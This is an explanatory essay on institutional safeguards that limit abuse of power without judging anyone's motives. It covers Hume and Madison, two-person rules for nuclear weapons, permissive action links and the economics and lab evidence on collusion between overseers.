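# Institutional safeguards that limit harm without verifying anyone's motives

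## What does it mean to limit harm without verifying motives?

A structural safeguard is a rule or arrangement that limits the harm an officeholder can do, whatever that person's motives. "Officeholder" here means anyone with a power they could abuse, such as a president, a missile technician, or a bank clerk who knows the vault combination. Examples of structural safeguards include a lock that needs two keys and a constitutional clause that bars a president from a third term. The people who design these safeguards do not have to find out whether the clerk is honest or whether the president wants to rule for life.

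The other way to guard a dangerous power is to give it only to people who deserve it. Plato took this about as far as it can go in the *Republic*. The political scientist David Lay Williams describes the scheme in Good Authority's *Trump sees himself as unconstrained. The Founders would disagree* (2026). Socrates would give all power to a small class of philosopher-rulers, after fifty years of education and tests of whether they could resist every temptation to put their own good before the city's. They could own no property and have no families. Those two bans are structural safeguards of a sort, since they remove temptation instead of measuring how well a candidate resists it, but the scheme still depends on choosing the right rulers.

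In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1988) argues that political theorists should ask how to keep a bad ruler from causing too much harm. Theorists from Plato to Marx had instead asked who should rule. Popper mentions ostracism, the Athenian practice of voting a citizen into exile. The Athenians meant it purely as a precaution, so they held no trial and did not regard the exile as guilty of anything.

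Selecting trustworthy people can work only if people differ in trustworthiness and somebody can tell them apart. The economist Geoffrey Brennan accepts that they differ. *Trust, Adjudication and the Quis Custodiet Problem* (Brennan 2000) reports that between a third and a half of subjects cooperate in laboratory games where all gain if everyone contributes but each does better by holding back. The difficulty is in identifying the trustworthy people. A post with wide discretion lets its holder exploit others, so the public wants an unselfish person in it, but selfish people are drawn to it. Selfish candidates therefore have a reason to pretend to be public-spirited.

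Mansbridge (2008) argues in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* that selection is still efficient when the people chosen are hard to monitor and must respond flexibly to decisions nobody can predict. For example, nobody can write out in advance what a diplomat should do in a crisis. But Mansbridge adds that selection also requires the chooser and the chosen to want similar things to begin with. For the most dangerous powers, nobody can confirm that they do.

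### Hume's maxim and Madison's premise

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic statement of the structural approach in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741). He wrote that in designing the checks of a constitution, "every man ought to be supposed a knave", with no aim but private interest. Otherwise, Hume thought, people have no security except the goodwill of their rulers, which he counted as no security at all. President Donald Trump described a check that depends on a ruler's goodwill in January 2026, when he told the *New York Times* that only his "own morality" could stop him. Good Authority notes that he was speaking of international affairs.

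Hume's maxim was that everyone in politics should be presumed a knave, though he did not believe that most people are knaves. He found it odd that a maxim could be true in politics and false in fact, and he gave two reasons. Honour restrains people who act alone, but a party applauds whatever serves the party, and its members soon learn to ignore everyone else's complaints. An assembly also decides by majority, so once self-interest moves most of its members, the whole body acts as if it had no honest member.

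There is a further reason to design for knaves, and it has to do with the costs of being wrong. Farrant and Paganelli (2005), in *Are Two Knaves Better than One?*, compare the possible mismatches between rules and people. If designers write rules for knaves and the officeholders turn out to be angels, the rules either never bite or cost some efficiency. If they write rules for angels and knaves arrive, the losses are large. A little algebra makes the point sharper. Suppose a safeguard costs *c* per term of office, whoever holds the post, in salaries, delay and lost discretion. Suppose a knave would do damage *L* without it, and a fraction *p* of holders are knaves. A safeguard that works is then worth having whenever

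*p* × *L* > *c*.

If *L* is the harm from an unauthorized missile launch and *c* is a second officer's pay, the second officer is worth paying for even if *p* is tiny. In this sense, the maxim is a rule for design and makes no claim about most people.

The same inequality shows where the maxim can mislead. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule criticizes a "precautionary" style of constitution-writing in which, as Harvard Law School summarizes it, rulemakers treat any possible abuse as certain. That amounts to setting *p* at 1 and forgetting what belongs in *c*. Vermeule's *Optimizing Constitutionalism* discusses the proposal to forbid the United States a standing army in peacetime. The ban was meant to protect liberty from a domestic despot, but Alexander Hamilton objected that it would leave the country open to invaders who would destroy liberty just as surely. Precaution can also have a less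 visible drawback. *Precautionary Constitutionalism in Ancient Athens* (2013) presents Athenian democratic institutions, such as choosing officials by lot, as a way to rule out the worst outcomes while giving up some of the best, since a lottery seldom picks either the most gifted tyrant or the most gifted statesman.

Hamilton took the knave maxim from Hume, according to the National Constitution Center's introduction to Hume's essay. But in *The Federalist 76*, which Brennan quotes against the maxim, Hamilton wrote that assuming everyone is venal is nearly as great an error as assuming everyone is upright. The two positions are consistent if the maxim is a way of testing a design.

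James Madison, who wrote many of the other *Federalist* essays defending the proposed American constitution, reached a similar position by considering the problem of faction. In *The Federalist 10*, Madison (1787) defined a faction as a group of citizens united by a passion or interest opposed to the rights of others or the good of the community. He argued that the causes of faction could be removed only by abolishing liberty, which would be worse than faction itself, or by giving everyone the same opinions and interests, which is impossible. He concluded that only its effects could be controlled. He also thought the country could not rely on wise leaders to reconcile the parties, because "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm."

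In *The Federalist 51*, Madison (1788) applied to officials the reasoning that *The Federalist 10* had applied mostly to groups of citizens. He wrote that "if angels were to govern men", a government would need no controls on itself. Elections were the main control, but experience had taught the need for "auxiliary precautions", and he proposed to use the rival interests of officials to make up for "the defect of better motives". Law & Liberty's *The Rational Federalist* compares his premise to an acid test. Madison tested his design against the officials he feared most, without believing that ordinary officials were that bad.

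Madison (1788) also wanted to choose rulers well. In *The Federalist 57*, he wrote that a constitution should first find rulers with wisdom and virtue, and then take precautions "for keeping them virtuous" while they hold power. His structural safeguards were a backup for cases in which selection had failed or power had changed the person selected.

### Consent, knowledge, jurisdiction and time

Designers of structural safeguards can ration four main things, the simplest of which is consent. Under a two-person rule, at least two authorized people must be present or agree before a critical act can go ahead. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made this a general principle of security in 1975, in a passage that Shostack quotes in *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*. Their examples are a bank safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people each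 give the correct command.

Institutions can also ration knowledge through compartmentalization, which means dividing secret information so that each person receives only the part needed for the job. The practice applies outside espionage as well. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes an airline where a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply, but cannot print the list of everyone on a flight. A police request for that list then has to go to a manager. In the strictest form, which the paper calls complete isolation, no information or control can flow between compartments.

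Separation of powers divides lawmaking, law enforcement and judging among branches of government, each with limited authority and able to resist the others. A president who wants to imprison a critic therefore needs a law passed by the legislature and a conviction from a court the president doesn't run. Madison thought this division would last only if the officials in each branch had their own reasons to defend it.

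The last kind of safeguard limits how long someone stays in a post. Rotation moves people out at fixed intervals, and a term limit is rotation applied to an elected or appointed office. Madison called limited terms the most effective precaution of all, but he meant frequent elections, which would keep members of the House mindful that their power would end and voters would review how they had used it. A term limit is stricter because it removes even an officeholder whom the voters would gladly keep.

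### Blocking and deterring

Any of these kinds of safeguard can work in two different ways. One is to block the harmful act, making it impossible for one person acting alone. The standard example is a lock with two keys. According to a passage that Shostack quotes, once two people hold the keys in separate places, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock.

A deterrent safeguard leaves a harmful act possible but attaches consequences to it. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a document stamped "Top Secret." An official with clearance can read it and could pass it to anyone, but the stamp warns of severe penalties for doing so. Audits, criminal laws against bribery, and the threat of impeachment work the same way.

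The closest parallel to this distinction in political theory is Philip Pettit's contrast between screens and sanctions, which Tena-Sánchez (2011) reviews in *Exploring Mechanisms of Institutional Design wich Promote Compliance*. Sanctions reward or punish conduct, whereas screens remove bad options or unsuitable people beforehand. The parallel is imperfect because Pettit's screens include removing a juror who has a stake in the case, while a blocking safeguard removes only the option.

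It is tempting to treat both kinds as equally indifferent to motives, but deterrence is not. An officeholder who weighs only consequences will hold back when

*q* × *F* > *B*,

where *B* is what the person stands to gain from the act, *F* is how much the punishment would hurt, and *q* is the chance of getting caught and punished. Each of these counts as the officeholder sees it. A long prison sentence means little to someone who is dying or has a flight booked to a country that will not extradite. To a believer in a great cause, *B* may outweigh any penalty a court can impose. And someone who expects to control the courts by the time the case comes up will put *q* near zero, at which point a harsher sentence adds nothing. Tena-Sánchez makes a milder version of the point about ordinary rule-breaking: people whom only punishment restrains will take any chance they think they can get away with,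 and real life nearly always supplies some. (He also reviews the claim that such sanctions make honest people behave worse, which is a separate dispute.)

Hume's maxim also depends on an assumption about what people want. Hume tells designers to suppose every man a knave, then adds, "By this interest we must govern him". Designers can manage this knave because they know he is greedy and ambitious. But Hume also observed that people will go further for a party than for their own gain. A partisan who is ready to lose money, office and freedom for the cause is harder to deter than someone who acts out of self-interest.

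Blocking safeguards do better here, since neither a zealot nor a thief can open a two-key lock with one key. But Saltzer and Schroeder warn that preventing all unauthorized use is a negative requirement, which means that showing a system meets it would require showing that its designers had anticipated every possible threat. They add that a mechanism that is logically impossible to defeat can create false confidence in the system around it. An officer with one key, for example, can still lie to the colleague who holds the other. Designers of blocking safeguards therefore don't have to guess what an officeholder wants, but they still have to guess what that person might try.

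### Four assumptions

All these designs depend on assumptions about the people around the officeholder, above all the overseers, who are the people or bodies responsible for applying the safeguards.

These safeguards depend partly on the checkers being independent of each other. Madison wanted each department to have "a will of its own", with as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others and no power over their pay. If one officer in a hundred would abuse a power, two officers chosen independently will both be abusers in about one in ten thousand pairs. If the first officer chooses the second, an abuser can pick another abuser, and the rate can rise towards one in a hundred.

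The person bound by the rule must also be unable to rewrite it. Madison wrote that "No man is allowed to be a judge in his own cause," but complained that legislators routinely are. Hume saw this problem in the British constitution of his day. Only the House of Commons could grant money, so it could have stripped the crown of its powers one by one by attaching conditions to each grant, and no other body was strong enough to confine it.

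Someone also has to enforce the rule. Vermeule argues that the circumstances that make a precaution necessary also give the people it binds a reason to undermine it, and may leave nobody else with a reason to defend it, in which case it has no benefit. Farrant and Paganelli make a related criticism of James Buchanan, the economist who revived Hume's way of thinking in the twentieth century. Buchanan assumed that politicians are knaves and proposed to restrain them with constitutional rules, but in Farrant and Paganelli's reading, he tacitly relied on angels to write and enforce the rules.

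The last assumption is that overseers notice violations in time. An auditor who finds a missing sum a year late can often still recover it, but if overseers take a year to notice that a president has packed the courts, there may be no independent court left to hear a complaint. Vermeule writes that, in the extreme, abuses "immunize themselves from correction", and this is the best argument for precautions over remedies after the fact.

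Hume also presumed that the members of large assemblies are "nearly equal in capacity and virtue", which is why he thought checks work regularly where several assemblies share power. He thought a single king or minister was harder to balance, because capacity varied so much from one to the next that a power too great for one might be too small for another. Someone who foresees and plans markedly better than their overseers can see before they do which rule will bind, which colleague might give way and which breach will go unnoticed until it no longer matters. If proposals to enhance human intelligence succeeded, some future officeholders could be far better planners than the people overseeing them, which raises the question of what would still restrain such officeholders. The fact that a safeguard has restrained ordinary schemers for centuries does not by itself show that it would restrain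 these far abler planners.

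## How do two-person rules guard nuclear weapons?

Armed forces have worked out the two-person rule in most detail for nuclear weapons. The US Air Force calls its version the two-person concept and sets out the current rules in *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), where "surety" means keeping weapons safe, secure and under authorized control. The rules aim to "minimize and detect opportunities" for a lone individual to do something wrong to a weapon, a weapon system or a critical component. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) quotes the 2013 version, which aimed to ensure that a lone individual "cannot" do such a thing. The safeguard was then described as blocking such acts, but its stated purpose is now partly to catch people.

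### Who counts as the second person

Under the two-person rule, each member of the pair needs the commander's authorization, a current reliability certificate, surety training, an assignment to the task and knowledge of its safety requirements. Each must also be someone who "can promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure." This last requirement is the hardest to meet, because the watcher has to understand the job almost as well as the person doing it. A cook could watch a technician all day without noticing a wrongly connected cable. Taken literally, the rule would leave a technician without a partner if they understood the equipment far better than every available colleague.

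The Air Force also forbids some pairings. Two people who hold only interim certification may not form a pair, and a guard who controls the entrance may not pair with somebody inside. An unqualified visitor needs two qualified escorts. Anyone with access to the Department of Energy's "Sigma 14" material, which covers ways of bypassing a weapon's protections, may not join a pair that could reach a weapon.

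A no-lone zone is an area where nobody may be alone with a weapon or its controls. The National Park Service's *History of Minuteman Missile Sites* describes the one at Delta One, a launch center in South Dakota that the Air Force shut down in 1993. A sign and a yellow line across the floor marked its edge. The launch officers carried sidearms and had authority to shoot to prevent sabotage or an unauthorized launch. Under the current instruction, units mark the zones at internal entrances but post nothing outside that would show an intruder where to go.

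A violation occurs whenever a lone person in a zone has had the chance to tamper with a weapon, so nobody has to work out what that person intended. Anyone who discovers a violation must report it, even if nothing looks out of place. A partner may step into a lavatory that gives no access to the weapon, provided the rest of the team knows where that person is and why. Members of a pair must also act at once to stop a wrong procedure and tell a supervisor about any deviation. If someone has stored a critical component improperly and investigators cannot rule out tampering, the component loses its certification.

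The Air Force also screens the people who have access to the weapons. *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article by Wiese, describes a reliability program that monitors whether they are mentally, physically and personally fit for the work. The program's manager at the Wyoming missile base told Wiese that the people who pass are open to the same temptations as the rest of society, which is a good reason to have both the screening and the two-person rule.

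### Launching a Minuteman missile

The United States keeps about 400 Minuteman III missiles in silos on the northern plains. Two officers staff each underground launch center, which is responsible for ten missiles, and five centers make up a squadron.

1. A coded order reaches the center, along with a code that unlocks the missiles the president has chosen to fire.
2. The officers open a safe that has two locks, each officer having the means to open only one. The caption to a photograph in the U.S. Air Force's *MAF life* confirms that both must unlock it.
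3. They take out the sealed authenticator, an envelope with a verification code inside, and compare that code with the one in the order. Both officers must accept the order as genuine before they send any command.
4. They enter the unlock code and enable the missiles. An officer whom Wiese interviewed compares this to cocking a pistol.
5. They turn the launch controls together. At Delta One, which controlled the older Minuteman II, the two key switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both, as the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* explains. In the current system the crew turns one key and three other switches at the same moment, which takes more hands than one person has.

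All this produces a single launch "vote". The officer in Wiese's article says that "one crew can't launch by themselves"; a second crew, in another center, has to go through the same steps and cast its own vote.

The written rules are a little less absolute. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) sets a minimum of 30 minutes on a "one-vote timer", so that other centers have time to notice a lone launch command and cancel it. The timer implies that a single vote can eventually take effect, presumably so that one surviving crew could retaliate after an attack had destroyed the others. In peacetime, then, other centers can veto a rogue crew's command only if someone is watching and acts before the timer runs out.

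To protect that veto, the Air Force requires at least two centers in a squadron to be able to monitor and inhibit every missile. A crew that sees signs of an unauthorized launch command must begin inhibiting it immediately. *Launch Control Equipment Building and Launch Control Center Walk-Through Description* (Cannon, 2018), a retired Air Force sergeant's account of the 1960s layout, mentions a plastic cover that could close over the launch panel to prevent accidents. Crews normally left it open because safety required instant access to the inhibit switch. Except during an advanced alert, if only one center can still monitor and inhibit, its crew must erase the launch codes from its equipment and keep only the code for cancelling a launch, so it cannot launch when no other center can stop it.

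The two officers inside the center are a weaker check than they appear, because one may be asleep. Jean (2025) reports seeing only a thin curtain between the resting officer and the one on watch in *Inside An F.E. Warren Air Force Base Secret Underground Missile Bunker*. Both must be awake when the authenticator safe is open, when an unlock code is in the panel, when the tamper seals are in doubt or when an outsider is in the room. A few senior commanders may visit without waking the sleeper, but only if they have never had access to the Air Force's studies of how an unauthorized launch might happen. For much of a shift, the waking officer is restrained by a lock that the sleeper would have to help open and a code that neither of them has.

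### A party who is not in the room

Two officers can agree to misuse a weapon, and so can two crews. A permissive action link, which is a coded lock on the weapon itself, guards against this. The warhead will not arm until someone enters the right code, which is kept by a higher command elsewhere.

The United States introduced these locks because, by 1960, it had placed many nuclear weapons with NATO forces in Europe while keeping legal custody of them. That December, members of Congress toured the bases with the physicist Harold Agnew and found allied aircraft standing ready with American bombs, guarded by a single young American soldier with a rifle. Agnew pressed for a lock, engineers at Sandia laboratory developed one, and in June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. An allied pilot or a rogue American officer who seized a locked weapon would still have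 needed the code to use it.

For missiles in silos, by contrast, the permissive action link is already open by the time a warhead goes onto its missile (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020, *Right of Launch*). The outside party's control therefore depends on the separate unlock code that comes with the launch order, and for Minuteman's first fifteen years the crews did not need a code from outside. Bruce Blair, who was a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974 and later studied nuclear command at Princeton, wrote that the code panel was permanently set to eight zeros and that the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else (Blair, 2015).

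The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair answered with the 1973 technical manual, which gives eight zeros as the normal setting, and with the 1977 history of Strategic Air Command, then in charge of the missiles. The history describes removing the enable code from the launch centers to end their "independent launch capability". This is strong evidence for the important part of Blair's claim, that the crews already had the code, whatever its digits were.

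Strategic Air Command made the change to save money. It wanted fewer crews, each working more frequent shifts, and offered to let them nap on duty as relief. According to Blair, crews had already been napping for years in breach of the two-person rule, and the Air Force had ignored it. Once the command officially allowed naps, it needed another way to stop the officer who was still awake from acting alone.

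An outside code restrains only people who don't have it. In interviews excerpted in the National Park Service's *Bruce Blair*, Blair says that the military, not the president, holds the unlock codes, and that the president's own codes prove the president's identity. The locks therefore restrain the crews much more than they restrain the commands that keep the codes.

These safeguards also weaken as war approaches. During the Middle East war of October 1973, Blair's crew received an order to raise its alert level and took the keys and launch codes out of the safe, so its two locks no longer protected them. In a worse case described by Blair and colleagues, a president who had ordered a limited strike and feared losing contact might release a universal unlock code so that commanders could continue. Every crew would then have what it needed to fire all its missiles. Ten officers control a squadron's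 50 missiles, and two votes would be enough to launch them. Changing the codes afterwards often takes a full day at a missile base, and longer for submarines at sea.

### The rule stops at the president

The crews check that an order is genuine, but nobody has the job of deciding whether the president should have given it. To order a strike, the president answers a Pentagon duty officer's challenge with the matching code from a card, and the command center then sends the order directly to the crews. Jacobson (2018) notes in *Q&A* that no Cabinet member can curb the president's authority to do this.

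In 1973, Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer training for missile duty, asked how a crew could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and discharged him in 1975, holding that a launch officer did not need to know the answer. Wiese explains that the reliability program weeds out both people who might launch without an order and people who would be less likely to turn their keys when ordered. Screening out the second group makes retaliation more certain, but it also removes the officers most likely to balk at a mad order.

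The usual defense of sole authority is speed. Blair estimated that a president would have six to 12 minutes to decide how to respond to an incoming attack, and an enemy who knew that retaliation needed several signatures might hope to strike before they could be gathered. Speed is a much weaker reason to give the president sole authority to start a nuclear war. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed in *The President and the Bomb* (2018) that the secretary of defense and the attorney general should have to certify any order for first use. But presidents nominate both officials and can dismiss them, so neither has the independence that Madison wanted in a check.

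Some people hope that the officers between the president and the weapons would stop a bad launch order. In November 2017 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held the first congressional hearing in more than four decades on the president's authority to order a nuclear strike. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told the senators that the military could refuse an illegal order. When asked what would happen next, he said he did not know. The right to refuse illegal orders also would not cover an order that was lawful but insane.

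The British prime minister alone can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, as the president can in the United States. But the crew of a British missile submarine can fire without a code from ashore, as the BBC reported in 2007, whereas American submariners need the combination to a safe, which arrives with the launch order. The British arrangement lets a crew act on the prime minister's sealed letter if an attack has destroyed the government. It also reflects an old preference for choosing the right people. According to the BBC, the Royal Navy resisted coded locks in the 1960s because it trusted its officers to obey orders. Several people on board still have to cooperate in a launch, but they all serve under the same captain.

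### The arithmetic of two people

Suppose that one person in 1,000 with access to a weapon would abuse it. Call that rate *p*, and let *r* be the chance that the second member of a pair would go along, given that the first is an abuser. The pair fails at the rate

*p* × *r*.

If the two are independent, *r* equals *p*, and the pair fails once in a million. If instead 10 percent of abusers have a like-minded partner or can recruit one, *r* is one in ten, and the pair fails once in 10,000. That is a hundred times the failure rate of independent pairs, with the same share of abusers in the force, but still a tenth of the rate for one person alone with the weapon.

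These are rates per pair, so the overall risk grows with the size of the force. A service that assigned 10,000 different pairs to the job would have roughly a 1 percent chance of any bad pair in the first case and could expect about one in the second.

Recruitment also changes which improvements help most. Adding a third independent person would cut the failure rate a thousandfold, to one in a billion, but only tenfold, to one in 100,000, if abusers can recruit the third person as easily as the second. Halving *p* through better screening would cut the failure rate to a quarter if people act independently, but only to half if they can be recruited. Once *r* is much larger than *p*, it makes more sense to lower *r*, for example by changing partners often or by requiring consent from someone the first person has never met. The second Minuteman crew and the outside unlock code both do this.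 Nobody has measured *p* or *r* for missile crews, but experiments on pairs who can profit by lying together give reason to doubt that *r* is as small as *p*.

The calculation covers deliberate abuse. Honest mistakes can be far more closely linked, because everyone on a team may believe the same false thing.

### Six warheads nobody checked

On August 29, 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber. All 12 should have carried dummy warheads, but the six under one wing carried nuclear ones. The bomber stood on the airfield overnight without the guard that nuclear weapons require, then flew to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana the next day. It sat there for about nine more hours before a ground crew noticed the nuclear warheads, which had been missing for around 36 hours without anyone knowing.

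Several groups could have caught the error. The team that took the missiles out of storage was supposed to inspect every warhead and didn't. The crew that towed them to the bomber and the crew that loaded them also failed to make the required check. The bomber's radar navigator looked only at the missiles under the wing with the dummies. Air Force investigators found that an informal process had replaced the formal system for tracking the missiles.

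Minot had enough people, and none of them was trying to steal or misuse a weapon. The two-person concept did little good because it applies to nuclear weapons, and the crews thought they were handling something else. Each group also had some reason to assume that the previous one had checked, so the later checks added little to the first.

The political scientist Scott Sagan had described this kind of failure three years earlier, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many people wanted more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan argued that more guards could mean less security, for three reasons. Each new guard might be the insider who helps the thieves. People also shirk when they believe someone else will do the checking. And managers who feel safer may take more risks, which uses up the safety the extra guards added.

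The point about insiders depends on how the extra people fit into the system. If any one of ten guards could let a thief in, and one guard in 1,000 would do so, the chance that at least one of the ten is corrupt is

1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.01,

or ten times the risk from a single guard. If a thief needs all ten to consent, each extra guard makes theft harder. Two-person rules are of the second sort, so Sagan's first argument hardly touches them. It does apply to armed protection. In 1984 two of Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards assassinated her, and either of them had the means to do it alone.

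Shirking is a more serious problem for two-person rules, since a partner who trusts a colleague may stop watching. Research on American aircraft carriers in the 1980s gives some grounds for optimism. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin saw crews use overlapping checks to catch errors in very dangerous work, with few serious accidents. Sagan doesn't deny that redundancy can help. He and these researchers disagree largely about how often organizations keep up the habits that make it work.

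Some U.S. Air Force rules do make shirking harder. Before a simulated launch test, two people who were not on the team that prepared the missile must carry out a "last-look" inspection. They must physically check a list of items, such as whether the first-stage ignition cable is disconnected and capped, rather than accept the earlier team's signature. During some maintenance at launch centers, the team must confirm a seal's serial number with someone off the site, who cannot see the work and so cannot simply take a colleague's word that the seal looks right.

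Nobody is publicly known to have launched or detonated an American nuclear weapon without authority. The two-person rule's contribution to that record is hard to measure because nobody knows how many people would have tried without it. The record of compliance with safety rules is worse. Blair cites a list, released under the Freedom of Information Act, of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013. Many were equipment faults, but some were deliberate violations.

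## What happens when the people checking each other collude?

Any safeguard that relies on a second person fails if that person joins in the wrongdoing. Collusion is secret cooperation between people who are supposed to check one another. Economists usually analyze it as a trade in which the person being overseen buys the overseer's silence.

### The price of silence

The economist Jean Tirole set out the standard model, first in a working paper, Tirole (1985), *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, and then in a 1986 journal article. In the model, a principal wants a job done, an agent does it, and a supervisor watches the agent on the principal's behalf. The agent knows something the principal does not, such as how difficult the job is, and profits from the principal's ignorance. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of the truth, and can hide that proof but not forge it. The agent therefore has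 a reason to pay the supervisor to hide the proof.

Suppose a city hires a contractor to dig trenches for water pipes. A trench costs $60,000 to dig in soft ground and $100,000 in rock, and half the sites are soft. The city cannot tell which are which, so it has to offer $100,000 everywhere, and the contractor pockets $40,000 at each soft site. The city then considers hiring an engineer whose tests can prove that the ground is soft at three-quarters of the soft sites, or three sites in eight overall. With proof in hand, the city pays only $60,000. An honest engineer therefore saves it an average of

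3/8 × $40,000 = $15,000 per site.

If the engineer is for sale, the contractor will pay anything up to $40,000 for silence. The city can outbid the contractor by rewarding the engineer for each proof, but paying $40,000 to save $40,000 gets it nowhere. Its one advantage is that bribes are clumsy. The engineer has to hide the money, spend it quietly and worry that the contractor will talk. Say that for these reasons a secret $40,000 is worth only $24,000 to the engineer. The engineer will report honestly when

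*R* > *k* × *D*,

where *R* is the reward for reporting, *D* is what the agent gains from silence, and *k* is the share of a bribe's value that survives the need for secrecy, here 0.6. A reward just above $24,000 is enough, and the city keeps nearly $16,000 each time the engineer exposes a soft site. Its average saving drops to about $6,000 per site.

An engineer who charges $8,000 per site is worth hiring only if they would refuse a bribe. The possibility of a bribe lowers the engineer's value by $9,000, even if the contractor never pays one. Tirole similarly argued that coalitions can greatly reduce supervision and communication within an organization.

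The city could also make *D* smaller by reimbursing the contractor's measured costs instead of paying a fixed price. The contractor would then gain less from lying about the ground, but would also have less reason to dig cheaply. Or the city could lower *k* by making bribes harder to arrange.

The engineer might also agree beforehand not to run the tests, so there would be no proof to reward. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) added this possibility to Tirole's model in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*. They found that the principal can ignore it if supervision is cheap and likely to turn something up, presumably because a supervisor who agreed not to look would give up a good chance of a reward.

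The model fits a city engineer better than it fits some of the most important overseers. A large reward would give a supervisor who could forge evidence a reason to accuse innocent people. The reward also has to grow with what the plotters stand to gain. Someone plotting to take over a country can promise a general a ministry or a fortune, and no government can routinely pay its generals more than that for loyalty. A supervisor who believes in the plotter's cause may also keep quiet without a bribe.

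### Partners who roll dice

The supervisor in Tirole's model only compares a reward with a bribe. Real people might be more honest, because lying in front of a partner is embarrassing, or less honest, because helping a partner feels like a decent thing to do.

In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) put German students in pairs for 20 rounds of dice. In each round, the first player rolled a die in private and typed in the result. The second player saw that number, rolled another die in private and typed in a second number. If the numbers matched, the round was worth that many euros to each player, and otherwise it was worth nothing. Because the rolls were private, nobody could be caught lying.

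Honest players would match in about 17 percent of rounds, but the 20 pairs who played under these rules reported matches in 81.5 percent. Another 36 students who played both parts alone reported matches in 55 percent. Half of the second players claimed a match in every round, which would almost never happen to an honest player. Partners also seemed to influence each other. Five of the first players reported a six every time, and all five of their partners claimed a match in all 20 rounds. Only five of the other 15 second players did so.

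In another version, the second player got a flat €1 per round whatever happened. Reported matches fell by about half, from 16.3 to 8.3 in 20 rounds. This is a good argument for making overseers' pay independent of what they report. But honest play would have produced only 3.3 matches, so some second players were lying purely for their partner's benefit.

This finding has replicated, which matters because several prominent findings about dishonesty have not, and journals have retracted some papers over suspect data. Weisel and Shalvi repeated the experiment with British students and found similar rates of lying, which did not change when they doubled the stakes. Wouda and colleagues independently reproduced the main result in 2017.

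Unlike an overseer checking an officer, the second player in these pairs had no duty to check the first and could not see the first player's die. The partners also could not cheat each other. *Trust and trustworthiness in the villain's dilemma* criticizes the earlier experiments for this, because real conspirators have to worry that a partner will run off with the money, and that worry might keep some of them honest.

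*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) pooled 123 experimental treatments, with 10,923 participants, in which groups could profit by lying. On a scale from 0 for honest reporting to 100 for the most profitable lie, the average was about 36. Groups lied less when their lies hurt a third party, such as a charity, than when only the experimenters paid. In repeated games, people lied more when their partners lied, and lying increased over successive rounds.

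Results for single treatments ran from about 0 to 96, and nearly all of that variation reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance, so the average of 36 is not a measure of how corrupt groups are. In *Meaningless Means #3*, Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2023) criticize a different meta-analysis of dishonesty for averaging experiments too unlike each other to combine. Leib and colleagues also left out every experiment that punished lying, so their results describe what groups do when lying goes unpunished. In *Scientific American*, Leib suggests pardoning whistleblowers for their own part in a scheme. In the inequality above, a pardon raises *R* without costing the principal money.

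### Does a second official reduce bribery?

Many governments require two officials to approve a decision, a rule often called the four-eyes principle. Schickora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested it on 192 participants in Munich. One player, the briber, could send up to 12 units of money to an official, and the experimenters tripled the amount. The official could reject the money or accept it. An official who accepted could either keep the bribe and do nothing or pay 4 units to do the briber a favor. The favor was worth 16 units to the briber and cost the public 24. The same players stayed together for ten rounds.

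In some groups two officials had to decide together. If they disagreed twice, they had a minute to exchange messages, and if they still disagreed, the honest choice stood. Either official could therefore veto a corrupt deal. If a quarter of single officials go along with a bribe, two such officials deciding independently should both go along with it only about 6 percent of the time.

Adding a second official made corruption more common, even though that official had a veto. The share of possible deals that succeeded rose from 25 percent with one official to 47 percent with two when each received the full tripled bribe, and to 42 percent when they had to split it.

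Schickora's explanation is that a briber cannot sue an official who takes the money and does nothing. A single official is often tempted to do that, and the briber then stops paying. Two officials who talked it over were better at seeing that delivering the favor would bring in more bribes in later rounds, and their messages show the pursuit of profit displacing concern for the public. Pairs were much more likely than single officials to go through with a deal for a large bribe. They were slightly less likely to do so for a small one, though most of those differences could have been due to chance.

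In *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, Frank, Li and colleagues (2015) found that groups in both China and Germany were more corrupt than individuals, whether they were paying bribes or taking them. The exception was German women, who were less corrupt in groups than alone. The data (Li, Bühren and Frank, 2015, *Converted data*) cover 504 students at the universities of Kassel and Nankai.

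Adding people does not always make corruption worse. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, found that putting a second person on the briber's side made no difference in a single round and reduced bribes when the game was repeated. The effect depends on whether the people involved come to see a shared interest in the deal. Schickora's officials had a chance to find one because they could chat and played ten rounds.

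The experiments undermine the assumption that a veto is enough when the people who hold it work side by side and share the proceeds. They don't show that organizations should go back to one official. The laboratory officials faced no investigators and no prison, and the harm they did was small. In a real ministry, a second official is also a potential witness.

### Moving people before they make friends

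No court will enforce a bribe, so the parties need some other reason to trust each other, usually that they expect to do business again. Rotation removes that reason, which lowers *k* in the inequality above, because a promise from a stranger is worth less than one from an old partner.

The economist Klaus Abbink tested this in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy* (2004), using a bribery game much like Schickora's but with a small risk of detection. In one condition, each briber played with the same official throughout; in the other, the experimenters reshuffled the pairs after every round. Reshuffling significantly reduced both the size of the bribes and the number of harmful decisions officials made in return.

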